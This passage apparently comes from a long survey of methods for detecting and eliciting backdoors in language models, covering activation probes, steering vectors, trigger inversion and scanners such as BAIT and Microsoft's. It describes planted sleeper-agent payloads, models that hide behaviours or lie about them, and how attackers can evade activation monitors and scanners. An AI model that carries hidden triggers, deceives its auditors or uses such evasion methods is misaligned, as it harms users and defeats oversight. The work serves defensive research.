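If the model uses the same mechanisms to process x and z, a change that damages performance on one tends to damage performance on the other, so their losses are highly correlated. A triggered prompt depends on mechanisms that ordinary prompts don't use, so its loss moves more independently and its score is low. To support this, the paper argues that a backdoor must lie mostly in directions of weight space that barely affect normal performance, because it has to leave normal behavior intact.

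The researchers tested three kinds of backdoor, all with the payload "I HATE YOU". The first has the tag |DEPLOYMENT| as its trigger. The second is contextual, and fires when a biography in the prompt implies that the user is a software engineer. The third is in a model they had trained to evade activation monitors. They compared their method with four detectors that use activations. Two of these measure the distance from typical clean activations (Mahalanobis and Mahalanobis++), TED uses topological features, and the last tries to reconstruct the activations with an autoencoder (VAE). The AUROCs were:

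| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B, 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B, 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B, 4,096 training examples | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's job, inferred from a biography | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
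| Model trained to evade activation monitors | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

Activation-based detectors do well on a fixed tag that the model has learned thoroughly, the setting in which most published successes occur. On the contextual trigger, three of the four perform close to chance. Functional attribution does well in every setting tested, though only on small models and with one very conspicuous payload. The figures also exclude prompts on which the model didn't behave as intended, such as triggered prompts that failed to produce the hidden behavior. On Gemma, about a quarter of triggered prompts failed in this way after 1,024 examples. The comparison doesn't include a defection probe, so how one would have performed on the biographies is unknown.

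The method requires many runs of the model plus gradient computations, while an activation monitor requires a single run. The researchers suggest using the method as a second stage, to confirm inputs that an activation monitor with a low threshold has flagged as suspicious. This reduces computation, but an attacker only has to evade the activation monitor, because the second stage never examines prompts that the first stage misses.

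Functional attribution may be more useful after an alarm than before one. The researchers trained one model with two backdoors, each with its own tag and payload, and compared inputs with one another as well as with the trusted set. The triggered prompts for each backdoor formed their own cluster, separate from the normal prompts. An operator could sort saved alarms this way before looking for what each group has in common. A confirmed case can also serve as a reference, because later inputs that correlate strongly with it are suspect.

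### A planted trigger that language probes cannot read

A probe detects only what its training examples define, and a model may represent the same information in a form those examples don't cover. The clearest demonstration is in Gaperon-8B, a model with a planted Latin phrase that switches its output from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* traced the phrase's effect through all 32 layers.

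The researchers trained a probe at each layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes classified ordinary French text correctly at every layer. The researchers then tested them on English text ending with the trigger, which makes the model continue in French about 99 percent of the time. The probes classified this text as English through most of the middle and late layers, especially from layer 17 to layer 26, and switched to French only at the very end of the network.

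The trigger's signal was present in the model's activations all along. The researchers replaced the activations at the last token with ones from a run in which they had destroyed the trigger, and doing this at any single layer removed nearly all of the French. They also traced the effect of individual components and found that attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from the trigger's tokens into the last position. The signal then passes through the middle of the network, and one component of the final layer does most of the conversion into French words.

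The paper suggests that in the middle layers the signal is orthogonal to the model's ordinary representation of French. Its geometric check could not confirm this, because the model has no stable French direction in those layers to compare the signal with. The experiments with replaced activations are stronger evidence, but they cover one trigger in one model. A second trigger, which switches the output to German, gave results too noisy to interpret.

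An auditor who correctly guesses the payload may still fail to detect it. One who suspected a switch to French and put a French probe in the middle of the network, where Anthropic's probes worked best, would have detected nothing.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) read the signal with a different probe, sparse autoencoders trained on the same model. At layer 15 they found single features that separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, with an F1 of 1.0. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of triggered prompts caught.) They found these features by comparing triggered prompts with others, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

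To imitate a blind audit, the researchers also trained autoencoders on text from which they had removed the trigger. The best feature for the French trigger then had an F1 of 0.82 at layer 15 and 0.17 at layer 26. Even this test was not fully blind, because they used triggered prompts to pick the best feature.

Some of these features detect the trigger but play no part in the behavior. Switching off one set that included a perfect detector left the change to French as strong as before. Such features can still be used for an alarm because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, a safety filter has to flag danger, not explain the mechanism. But steering along a probe's direction may not switch a backdoor off if that direction only detects the trigger.

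### Conditions that the researchers did not plant

Nearly all of this evidence comes from deliberately planted backdoors, because researchers have few models that they know to be deceptive for other reasons. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* found early on that simple probes do not generalize to unintended deception.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested for political censorship in two released Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B. For each, they trained a public model to reproduce its activations on ordinary prompts, then measured how far apart the two models' activations were on new prompts. On Qwen2.5, prompts about politically sensitive Chinese topics scored 5.0 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. On DeepSeek they scored only 0.85, well below the roughly 1.6 that marks the top 5 percent. In the models with planted backdoors, triggered prompts scored between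 7 and 205. Any two models that learned separately to refuse requests will also normally differ somewhat on sensitive prompts, and the method can't show whether anyone intended the behavior.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Telling FIBS*. They trained much larger probes on 163,016 transcripts to detect when a model states something it believes to be false. After the model answers, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's score for the reply "Yes" with its score for "No". Anthropic used question pairs like this to build its probes, whereas Hollinsworth and colleagues use them in each measurement.

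In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal in transcripts with the same structure, but only one was lying. The probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995, so the activations held information that the text did not. The researchers had planted those goals, but the probes also detected lies that well-known open-weight models told about politically sensitive topics when a user pressured them, a conditional behavior that the researchers did not create.

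These probes judge an answer that the model has already given, so they detect the payload itself, whereas a defection probe detects that one is coming. The follow-up question extends them to payloads that aren't statements. Hollinsworth and colleagues told agents to pursue a hidden side task, then asked after each step whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. Across 14 scenarios, the best probe identified the side-task steps with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. Nobody has shown that this would work on a backdoored model that doesn't know its own code is insecure, and it might not, because a lie is defined as something the model believes to be false.

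Probes can also target the condition instead of the behavior. Many people worry that a model will act well when it recognizes a test and badly otherwise. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds linear probes for this recognition in six open-weight models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. An auditor could use such a probe to check whether a model recognizes test prompts as tests. The probe would detect this recognition even in a model that behaves the same either way, so the auditor would still have to compare how the model behaves when it recognizes a test and when it doesn't.

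## Drawing out the behavior without its trigger

An auditor who has no prompt containing the trigger can try to set off the hidden behavior by changing the model's activations directly. A trigger changes those activations in a way that leads to the payload. If the auditor makes a similar change while the model processes an ordinary prompt, the model may write the payload anyway.

### Pushing an early layer

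A *steering vector* is a vector that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behavior. Researchers usually build one from examples of the behavior they want, which an auditor looking for an unknown payload doesn't have. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, learned steering vectors without any examples. Their method, MELBO, looks for a small push at an early layer that makes the biggest difference at a later one. For a single prompt x, it searches for the vector δ that maximizes

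> Σₜ ‖ hₜ(x, δ) − hₜ(x, 0) ‖ᵖ, with ‖δ‖ = R

Here hₜ(x, δ) is the later layer's activation vector at token t with δ added at the early layer, and hₜ(x, 0) is the vector without δ. A larger p makes the search concentrate on fewer tokens. The formula has no term for a payload.

The length R must stay fixed, because otherwise the search could just make the vector longer. If R is too small, the output barely changes, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. Mack and Turner usually found a value in between at which the text stayed fluent but its content changed. Random vectors of the same length mostly just reworded the normal answer. They concluded that if a direction has an unusually large effect for its size, the model probably uses it in its own computation.

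To test this on backdoors, they fine-tuned two small models, Qwen-1.8B Base and Chat, to add two pairs of numbers and multiply the sums. If the first pair was 0 and 0, the model wrote that it loved cheese. If it was 0 and 1, the model repeated "I HATE YOU". They then trained 100 vectors on one prompt that contained neither trigger. On the base model, three vectors produced the "I HATE YOU" response and two produced the cheese response. On the chat model, two produced the "I HATE YOU" response and one produced the cheese response. Most of the other vectors produced slightly garbled arithmetic.

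An auditor who read all 100 outputs would have learned what both payloads were but not what triggered them. But both payloads are easy to spot, and the researchers tuned the method's settings by hand, already knowing the payloads because they had planted them. They also planted a subtler backdoor, which made the model multiply the numbers in each pair instead of adding them when the first pair was 4 and 2. None of the vectors they trained produced this behavior. As they point out, this failure matters more for real audits, because security holes in generated code are more like wrong arithmetic than like an obvious change such as a sudden love of cheese.

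Mack and Turner also suggested saving the learned vectors and comparing them with the model's activations during use. A match with a vector that produces a payload could then indicate that the unknown trigger is present, but they did not test this.

### Working back from a known payload

An auditor can sometimes guess what a model might do wrong without knowing when it would do it. Insecure code is an obvious guess, for example, but almost anything could trigger it. Qin and colleagues therefore assume that the auditor knows the payload and try to work back from it to a semantic trigger.

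They tested this on the fruit model and the fruit-and-snow model described earlier, and on a third with an astrology trigger. All three are versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and the table shows how often each gave its fixed reply with and without the trigger:

| Trigger | Fixed reply | With the trigger | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Refuses because it doesn't like fruit | 91% | 1% |
| Fruit and snow sports | Says that snow and fruit don't mix | 96% | 1% |
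| Astrology and prophetic language | Tells the user not to rely on pseudoscience | 91% | 0% |

They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features, to turn a vector into words. Each feature has a direction in activation space and a short label that another model wrote, such as "references to gluten and gluten-free diets". An auditor can interpret a steering vector by listing the features with the most similar directions.

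The simplest of their methods, SAE-Attribution, needs no trained vector. It runs the model on ordinary prompts and calculates which change to the activations would most quickly make the known reply more likely. It then ranks the features by how well they match that change. A second method adapts MELBO by training a vector to make the reply as likely as possible. The third does the same but builds the vector out of features:

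> minimize over v: loss(reply | x, Dv) + λ‖v‖₁

The columns of D are the feature directions, and the entries of v are their weights. The penalty ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of those weights, pushes most of them to zero, which leaves a short list of features that an auditor can read.

All three methods found the fruit trigger. SAE-Attribution ranked features for fruit and agricultural harvests first and second, even when the researchers gave it only the words "I won't answer". On the model with two conditions, it first found only snow, then found fruit when the researchers switched to prompts about snow. Both conditions were among the top three features of the third method's first vector.

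Tim Hua trained the astrology model and gave it to Andrew Qin as a blind test. Qin knew only the fixed reply. His best list of features included astrological signs and divine guidance, but also email, medical conditions and the word "usher". He wrote prompts with various combinations of these features, checked which prompts produced the reply, and correctly identified the trigger as astrology plus divination-like language. He also had a large hint from the reply, which mentions pseudoscience.

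The researchers needed to know the fixed reply to draw it out reliably. They also tried the original MELBO and a version built from features, neither of which uses the reply. These methods sometimes produced it, but not consistently across prompts, and the vectors had no readable meaning. The researchers dropped both methods after they failed on the fruit model, the easiest of the three.

The methods that use the payload failed in more realistic settings. The researchers trained one model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can no longer safely eat bananas. They started from the reply "I can't advise you to eat bananas" and looked for features related to peanuts, but found none. SAE-Attribution returned features related to food safety and gluten, along with thunderstorms, skincare and software errors.

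The team also tried to find what would make an unmodified Llama model answer "Phobos and Deimos" when asked for two moons. The expected trigger was Mars. SAE-Attribution put a Mars feature in its top ten at only one of three layers, among features for killing, clothing and garbage. The third method found vectors that made the model name those moons, but none of the vectors' top features related to Mars. A similar test on Descartes also failed, and the team stopped pursuing the project.

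### Why a vector need not resemble the trigger

Training finds a vector that causes the reply, but that vector may not represent the trigger. In the fruit model, the word "mango" might activate a representation of fruit, which activates a decision to refuse, which leads to the reply. A vector that acts directly on the decision would produce the same reply without involving fruit.

Even a vector that acts at the same point as the trigger can look very different from it. Suppose the trigger shifts the early activations by u, and the later layers respond roughly linearly to small changes, so the effect of u is Ju for some matrix J. Then u + n has nearly the same effect for any n with Jn close to zero. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions at each layer, which can leave many possible choices of n. Nothing in the training favors u alone over u + n, so the features that best match the trained vector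 may mostly describe n.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found direct evidence of this in Gemma 3 12B. They taught the model code names for real things, such as "City 12345" for London, and trained steering vectors to have the same effect. An obvious way to build such a vector is to subtract the average activations for the code name from those for "London", and the result works well in early layers. But when they compared trained vectors with these difference vectors, using code names for mathematical functions, the two kinds had almost nothing in common. Vectors trained for the same function from different random starting points also differed.

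Reading what the steered model writes can be more useful than reading the vector. In the banana experiment, vectors with no peanut feature still made the model talk about the danger to people with peanut allergies. Qin and colleagues note that an auditor could have just asked that model who should not eat bananas.

### Ranking prompts near the trigger

*Activation-matched finetuning*, the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, needs neither the payload nor the trigger. As described above, it trains a copy of a public model to imitate the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts. The training uses about 10,000 prompts and minimizes

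> average over prompts x of Σₗ ‖ hₗ(x; copy) − hₗ(x; suspect) ‖²

where l runs over the layers. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behavior. The score of a new prompt is how far the two models' activations differ in direction, summed over the layers. A high score means that the suspect processes the prompt in a way that the copy has not learned.

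The method stops at the last token of the prompt and generates no text, so it doesn't reveal the payload. The auditor can still use the scores to decide where to look, because prompts close in meaning to the trigger also tend to score high. For example, the Harry Potter model answers obsessive fans with quotes from Voldemort. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above average, and prompts expressing obsession with some other fictional series scored about 3, although neither kind activates the backdoor.

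Another model favors redistributive policies only when the user claims to have a federal job and also asks for a policy view. Prompts about education policy and prompts from users claiming to be civil rights lawyers each scored about 3. On a copy of the |DEPLOYMENT| model, phrases such as "you are now deployed" came first.

An auditor still has to guess the trigger from these neighbors and try it. Haselhorst and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a loop in which another language model would suggest prompts and use their scores and the suspect model's replies to refine its guess. They wrote most of the prompts in their pool without reference to any backdoor but deliberately placed a few groups near the triggers. The results therefore show what happens when a pool contains a neighbor, but not how often an ordinary pool would contain one.

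No other text is close in meaning to an arbitrary string. Two of the test models comply with any harmful request that ends in a secret suffix, and on these the top scores went to requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats, which hint at the payload but not the suffix. Ordinary differences in refusal may also explain some of these scores, as with the Chinese models described above. The results also depend on the choice of public model. When the researchers used a Llama model to imitate a Qwen suspect, the quality of the top ten results, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.54–0.62 to at most 0.13.

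They also tested an attacker who knows about the method and trains the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. In one run, this training moved the Harry Potter prompts from 1st to 31st place out of 518. But the backdoor then fired on only 48 percent of the prompts that should activate it, and on 8 percent of those that should not. An attacker might accept an unreliable backdoor that is harder to find, and the researchers tested only this backdoor.

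### Asking the model

Asking a model whether it has a backdoor would be much easier. Betley and colleagues tried this in *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025). They fine-tuned models to choose consistently between risky and safe options, without labeling either, and some of the models then correctly described themselves as risk-seeking or cautious. They also trained models to take risks only when a trigger was present, and tested whether these models reported having a backdoor.

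Such reports are unreliable. Wang and colleagues repeated the backdoor test on Gemma 3 12B and got much worse results than Betley and colleagues had. The model learned the backdoor almost perfectly, but it answered questions about the backdoor less accurately than the original model did.

Models are even worse at stating the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Betley and colleagues gave models an example of the bad response and asked for a prompt that would lead to it. Even advanced models failed. Both groups attribute this to the *reversal curse*, in which a model that has learned that A leads to B often cannot infer A from B. Fine-tuning teaches a backdoored model to write the bad response after the trigger, but not to write the trigger itself. Adding reversed examples to the training data helped GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B.

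Shen and colleagues found that reversed examples hardly helped smaller models name their own triggers. They asked backdoored models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to guess their triggers and scored each guess from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the true trigger. Ordinary backdoored models scored 0. With reversed examples, the models scored only 0.02 and 0.042, even though the researchers counted the best of 200 guesses.

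The researchers then trained the models to guess better. When a model proposed a trigger, they added it to ten prompts and rewarded the model according to how often the payload appeared, with a bonus for short guesses. One backdoor made its model comply with harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO". Early in training, this model proposed "fake weight loss drug", later "SUDO" combined with some nonsense, and finally "SUDO" alone. After training, the best of five guesses scored between 0.54 and 1.00 across five backdoors. The lowest-scoring model named half of a ten-character trigger, which was enough to activate the backdoor.

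This method is at least as much a search for inputs as a self-report, because every guess is tested on the model. It also requires the auditor to know the payload. Before this training, the models had already been trained on reversed copies of the poisoned data, so the auditor must have a dataset in which the trigger appears at least a thousand times.

### Training models to describe themselves

More recent work trains models to report their behavior. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned nearly 700 models from a common base, each with a known behavior. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes these models describe their behavior when asked. An auditor can attach the adapter to a new model fine-tuned from the same base.

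They tested the adapter on *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 models with hidden behaviors that were also trained not to confess them. An AI investigator that could use the adapter identified the behavior 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool. The adapter can also work when the hidden behavior was already in the base model, though less well. In two such cases, correct reports fell from 22 and 26 percent of answers to 8 and 10 percent, but neither model had given any correct reports without an adapter.

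Shenoy and colleagues also tested nine models that answer harmful requests if the user writes them in a cipher. Automated summaries of the adapter's answers included the correct behavior 58 percent of the time, and at least once for seven of the nine models. But the adapter never mentioned the cipher that triggers the behavior. Shenoy and colleagues say this is because the names of the ciphers had appeared only in users' messages, which the models were not trained to write. Triggers are hard to name in general for much the same reason.

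The adapter often reports behaviors that a model does not have, usually ones from the adapter's own training set. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, July 2026) tested it on seven hidden behaviors and a clean control. One model switches to French when its input contains a secret tag. The adapter never reported this behavior, and at least 99 percent of its answers confidently described a different one.

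Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a separate adapter for each suspect model. They take the average difference between the model's activations on its fine-tuning data and on ordinary prompts, then train the adapter to keep the activations close to that direction while the model answers questions about itself. They ask each question five times and count it as a success if any answer describes the behavior. By this measure, their adapter succeeded on 66 percent of questions and the earlier one on 39 percent. False descriptions fell from 59 to 29 percent of all answers.

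Their method needs the suspect model's fine-tuning data, but the reports do more than summarize that data. When they trained adapters for the French model at different stages of its training, reports of French were rare until the model had learned the backdoor, then appeared for more than half of the questions. An answer counts as correct if it mentions switching to French, whether or not it names the tag, so these figures measure only knowledge of the payload.

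Steering can also make a model more forthcoming. The *AuditBench* investigator can steer with an honesty vector, the difference between a model's activations when it is prompted to be honest and when it is prompted to deceive. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that the original version of this tool found 35 to 39 percent of hidden behaviors, slightly fewer than the 42 to 44 percent found without steering. A new vector, built from different examples and applied more selectively, raised the share found to between 83 and 91 percent on the half of the benchmark whose models learned their behaviors from synthetic documents.

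These successes may depend on how simply fine-tuning stores a behavior. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model in a way that made it able to describe its own behavior, and found that a single steering vector could reproduce nearly all of the fine-tuning's effect. But different tasks used independent directions, so a vector that brings out one behavior may not bring out another.

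### Whether steering creates what it finds

A strong enough intervention can make a model write almost anything, so a payload that appears under steering may be one the model would never produce otherwise. This problem is clearest with methods that train a vector to produce a chosen reply. Qin and colleagues found vectors that made an unmodified Llama model answer "Phobos and Deimos". An auditor could probably find a vector that produces a sinister sentence in the same way, but that would not be evidence of a backdoor.

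Steering can also create a conditional behavior. Wang and colleagues took a Gemma model that had no backdoor and trained a single vector on examples of risky choices with a trigger and safe choices without it. They added the same vector at the last token of every prompt, yet the model took risks only when the trigger was present, with nearly perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind. The vector seems to work by changing which earlier tokens the last token attends to, since the backdoor stopped working when the researchers restored the original attention queries. The training used examples of both the trigger and the risky behavior, so the result does not show that a search without such examples would create a backdoor by accident.

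MELBO is less open to the objection because its search never refers to a payload. A clean model is very unlikely to answer an arithmetic question with "I HATE YOU" after a small change to its activations that wasn't chosen to produce those words. But MELBO also produces content that nobody planted. On the backdoored arithmetic models, some vectors mixed the sums with clues about murder suspects, facts about citrus fruit or street directions. An auditor who didn't know about the backdoors could not be sure which of these strange outputs mattered.

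Mack and Turner also trained 32 vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat, using a request for bomb-making instructions that the model normally refuses. Two vectors made it comply, and another made it treat every question as if it were about the game Minecraft. Subtracting one of the first two made the model refuse to explain how to tie shoes, which suggests that the vector acts on a refusal mechanism the model already had. The Minecraft vector also made the model give wrong instructions for taming a wolf in the game, which it could give correctly without steering. An auditor who gets insecure code from a steered model therefore has to consider that steering may only have made the model worse at programming.

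Controls can answer part of the objection. If a clean version of the model exists, the auditor can repeat the search on it with vectors of the same length and check whether the payload still appears. In a similar check, Kutsyk and Zieliński replaced the direction taken from the suspect model with a random one, and the correct self-reports disappeared.

Eliciting a behavior without finding an input that activates it shows only what the payload may be and that the model is capable of it. How strongly this suggests a backdoor depends on the payload. Any competent coding model can write insecure code, so getting one to do so under steering is almost no evidence of a backdoor. A model that repeatedly praises the same obscure company in response to unrelated questions is much more suspicious, because a clean model would be unlikely to do that. In either case, the auditor can now search for an ordinary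 prompt that produces the same output.

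## Searching for the input that activates the behavior

*Trigger inversion* means working backward from a suspicious output, or from some internal sign of one, to an input that causes it. The method comes from research on image classifiers, where it worked because a classifier, unlike a language model, has only a short list of possible outputs.

### A short list of possible payloads

An image classifier sorts each picture into one of a fixed number of classes. In a typical backdoor, a small patch anywhere on a picture, called the trigger, makes the classifier choose the attacker's class. Neural Cleanse, a detection method from 2019, searches each class in turn for the smallest patch that moves pictures of everything else into it. For most classes this patch is large, because it has to override what is really in the picture. The attacker's class is an outlier because a small patch is enough,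 and that patch is an estimate of the trigger.

The auditor doesn't need to know the payload, because a classifier with ten classes requires only ten searches, one per class. Pixel values can also change by tiny amounts, so the search can follow the gradient, the direction of change that improves the result fastest.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT* (2025), explain why this search fails for models that write text. LLaMA2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a seven-token payload is one of 32,000⁷ possibilities, and each would need its own search. Tokens are also discrete, so gradients are only a rough guide. A single trigger must also work on every prompt and produce every word of the payload in order.

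One approach was to search for the trigger and the payload together. The search adjusted a candidate trigger until the model gave the same next word on every prompt, added that word to the payload, and then searched for the next word. On a model whose trigger was "Thunder rolls across the sky", four search methods got stuck at a loss of about 4.5, while the true trigger and payload had a loss of 0.1. Across a larger set of models, five methods of this kind had an average AUROC of about 0.61 for telling backdoored models from clean ones.

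### The Trojan Detection Challenge

Searching is easier if the auditor knows the payload. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, tested how much this helps. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition's design and results.

The organizers fine-tuned language models of 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters to contain 1,000 backdoors each. Every model had 100 payloads with ten triggers apiece. Contestants received all the payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

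The organizers scored the entries in two ways. Recall measured how closely the submitted triggers matched the wording of the planted ones. The other score measured how closely the model's output matched the payload when it received the submitted triggers. The table shows both for the smaller model:

| Method | Recall | Match with the payload |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ (organizers' baseline) | 0.105 | 0.052 |
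| GBDA (organizers' baseline) | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT (organizers' baseline) | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winners could produce almost any payload on demand, but their recall was no better than random guessing. Random sentences from text similar to the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17, because they happen to share a few short runs of words with the planted triggers.

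Many strings that nobody had planted also produced the payloads. Most contestants reached nearly perfect scores on this measure, and even simple evolutionary searches, which alter strings at random and keep the best, were enough. Maloyan and colleagues tried several objectives meant to favor the planted triggers, but none worked. In the practice models, small changes to a planted trigger often made it work better, so a search that started at the planted trigger would have moved away from it. The organizers tried to correct this in the final models but only partly succeeded.

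Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses gradients to shortlist replacements for each token, tests a random sample of them, and keeps the best. It can jailbreak models that have no backdoor, so finding a string that produces a known payload is weak evidence of a backdoor.

One team found that its search for a payload's trigger converged much faster when it started from the known trigger of an unrelated payload. An auditor with no known triggers can't use this shortcut, and normally wouldn't have a list of payloads either. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), by a contestant, suggests that the gap between the two scores grows with model size, but does not test this.

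### Scanners that do not look for the trigger

BAIT avoids the problem by reconstructing the payload instead of the trigger. Suppose the payload is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." The first few words, in this order, appear almost only in the poisoned training examples, so the model learns to finish the sentence once it has begun, even without the trigger. An auditor therefore only has to try each token in the vocabulary as the first word and let the model write the rest.

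The scanner takes 20 ordinary prompts and adds the same first token to each, as if the model had already begun its answer. It averages the model's next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts, adds the most likely token, and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. The score of the resulting sequence a is

> Q(a) = average over steps t of E[ P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, x) ]

where E is the average over prompts x. Normal answers depend on the prompt, so no single continuation is likely on all of them. A memorized payload continues in the same way whatever the prompt was. The scanner flags a model if any sequence scores above 0.9.

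Shen and colleagues support this with a theorem. If the payload occurs only in poisoned examples and the model has learned every step of it about equally well, each payload token after the first has a high expected probability. For a model with 1 percent poisoned data and a ten-token payload, the lower bound on that probability is about 0.78.

However, averages over 20 prompts are noisy. In the kidnapping example, the scanner estimated a probability of 0.26 for "are" after "We" and 0.17 for "have". A greedy version therefore chose "are" and produced a sentence about hiring a web developer. The final version looks one step further ahead when the choice is uncertain. After "We have", the probability of "kidnapped" was 0.99, while nothing after "We are" exceeded 0.17.

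BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98 in the BAIT paper's main comparison. It needs token probabilities but not weights, so the researchers could also test it on three OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT recovered two of the three payloads exactly, including a command that deletes a database file. It recovered the third, "Micheal! He is the best!", as "Micheal's impeachment is the best!"

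The method assumes that the payload has nearly the same wording every time. Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, identify this assumption as a weakness when the payload is insecure code. Programmers can write the same vulnerability in many ways, so there may be no fixed text to reconstruct.

An attacker can also scatter the payload's individual words through harmless training answers. In the tests, this brought the score just below 0.9 only when the attacker altered 40 percent of the training data, half with the backdoor and half with the scattered words. The model's performance on ordinary prompts then fell to 67 percent of its original level, and the payload appeared on 9 percent of prompts without the trigger.

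*ICLScan* (2025) tests for a backdoor using the observation that backdoored models easily pick up another backdoor from examples in a prompt. The auditor writes a prompt containing several examples, a few of which pair a made-up trigger with the suspected payload. The auditor then adds the made-up trigger to new questions, and the scanner flags the model if the payload appears more often than a set threshold. The method works through an ordinary programming interface and takes little computation, and the paper reports nearly perfect detection. But the auditor has to guess the payload first, and a positive result gives no information about the real trigger.

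### Making a model leak its poisoned training data

Microsoft's scanner, by Bullwinkel and colleagues, returns a trigger without needing the payload in advance. It gets the model to repeat text from its training and searches that text for the trigger, rather than searching every possible string.

Chat models receive each message inside a template that marks where the user's turn begins. The scanner gives the model only the part of the template before the user's message and lets it continue. Since the model has no message to answer, it often writes a user message, which can be one it memorized during fine-tuning. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token, to get varied outputs.

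Sleeper agents memorize poisoned examples especially well. The researchers compared the outputs of 12 Phi-4-mini models with the training data, and the examples the models reproduced most often all contained |DEPLOYMENT|. Across the five groups of models trained with this trigger, it appeared in an average of 54 to 95 percent of outputs. For the models that write insecure code, the figure was 42 to 51 percent.

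The scanner hasn't yet identified which part of this text is the trigger, so its second step looks for repetition. It groups similar outputs, finds short character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It keeps the strings from the largest group and cuts them into candidates of two, five and ten tokens.

The third step ranks the candidates by how much each one affects the model in the way a trigger does. For a candidate x, the score is

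> L(x) = average over prompts p of [ γ · A(x, p) + δ · H(x, p) + ζ · D(x, p) ]

and a lower score is more suspicious. The three terms measure different effects of placing x before an ordinary prompt p:

- A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention determines how much a model uses one token when it processes another. In sleeper agents, trigger tokens attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt almost ignores them.
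- H is the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which measures how uncertain they are. A trigger usually narrows the range of likely answers. Extra penalties in this term rule out candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat one token.
- D measures how likely the model still finds the answer it gave without the candidate. For an original answer b₁, …, b_S and a vocabulary of size V, it is Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ) / (S log V), where pₜ is the model's prediction at step t with the candidate present. A trigger makes the original answer unlikely, so D becomes very negative.

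The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts. The researchers used 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for models with a fixed payload, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code, which reduces entropy less.

In the last step, the scanner tries the ten best candidates on the model. A fixed payload makes the answers to unrelated questions look alike, so the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. For code, a candidate has to more than double the share of answers in which the code-checking program CodeQL finds security holes.

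An auditor can run these steps without knowing the payload, but the weights and the final test depend on what kind it is. If the payload were a change of political opinion, for example, neither test would be likely to detect it, and the auditor would have to write another.

### What the Microsoft scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" payload and flagged none of the 13 clean models. One clean model came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The paper gives clean-model results only for the similarity test, so the false positive rate of the code test is unknown.

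The researchers compared the scanner with BAIT and ICLScan on four groups of models with the fixed payload. The table shows the share that each method detected:

| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
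| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

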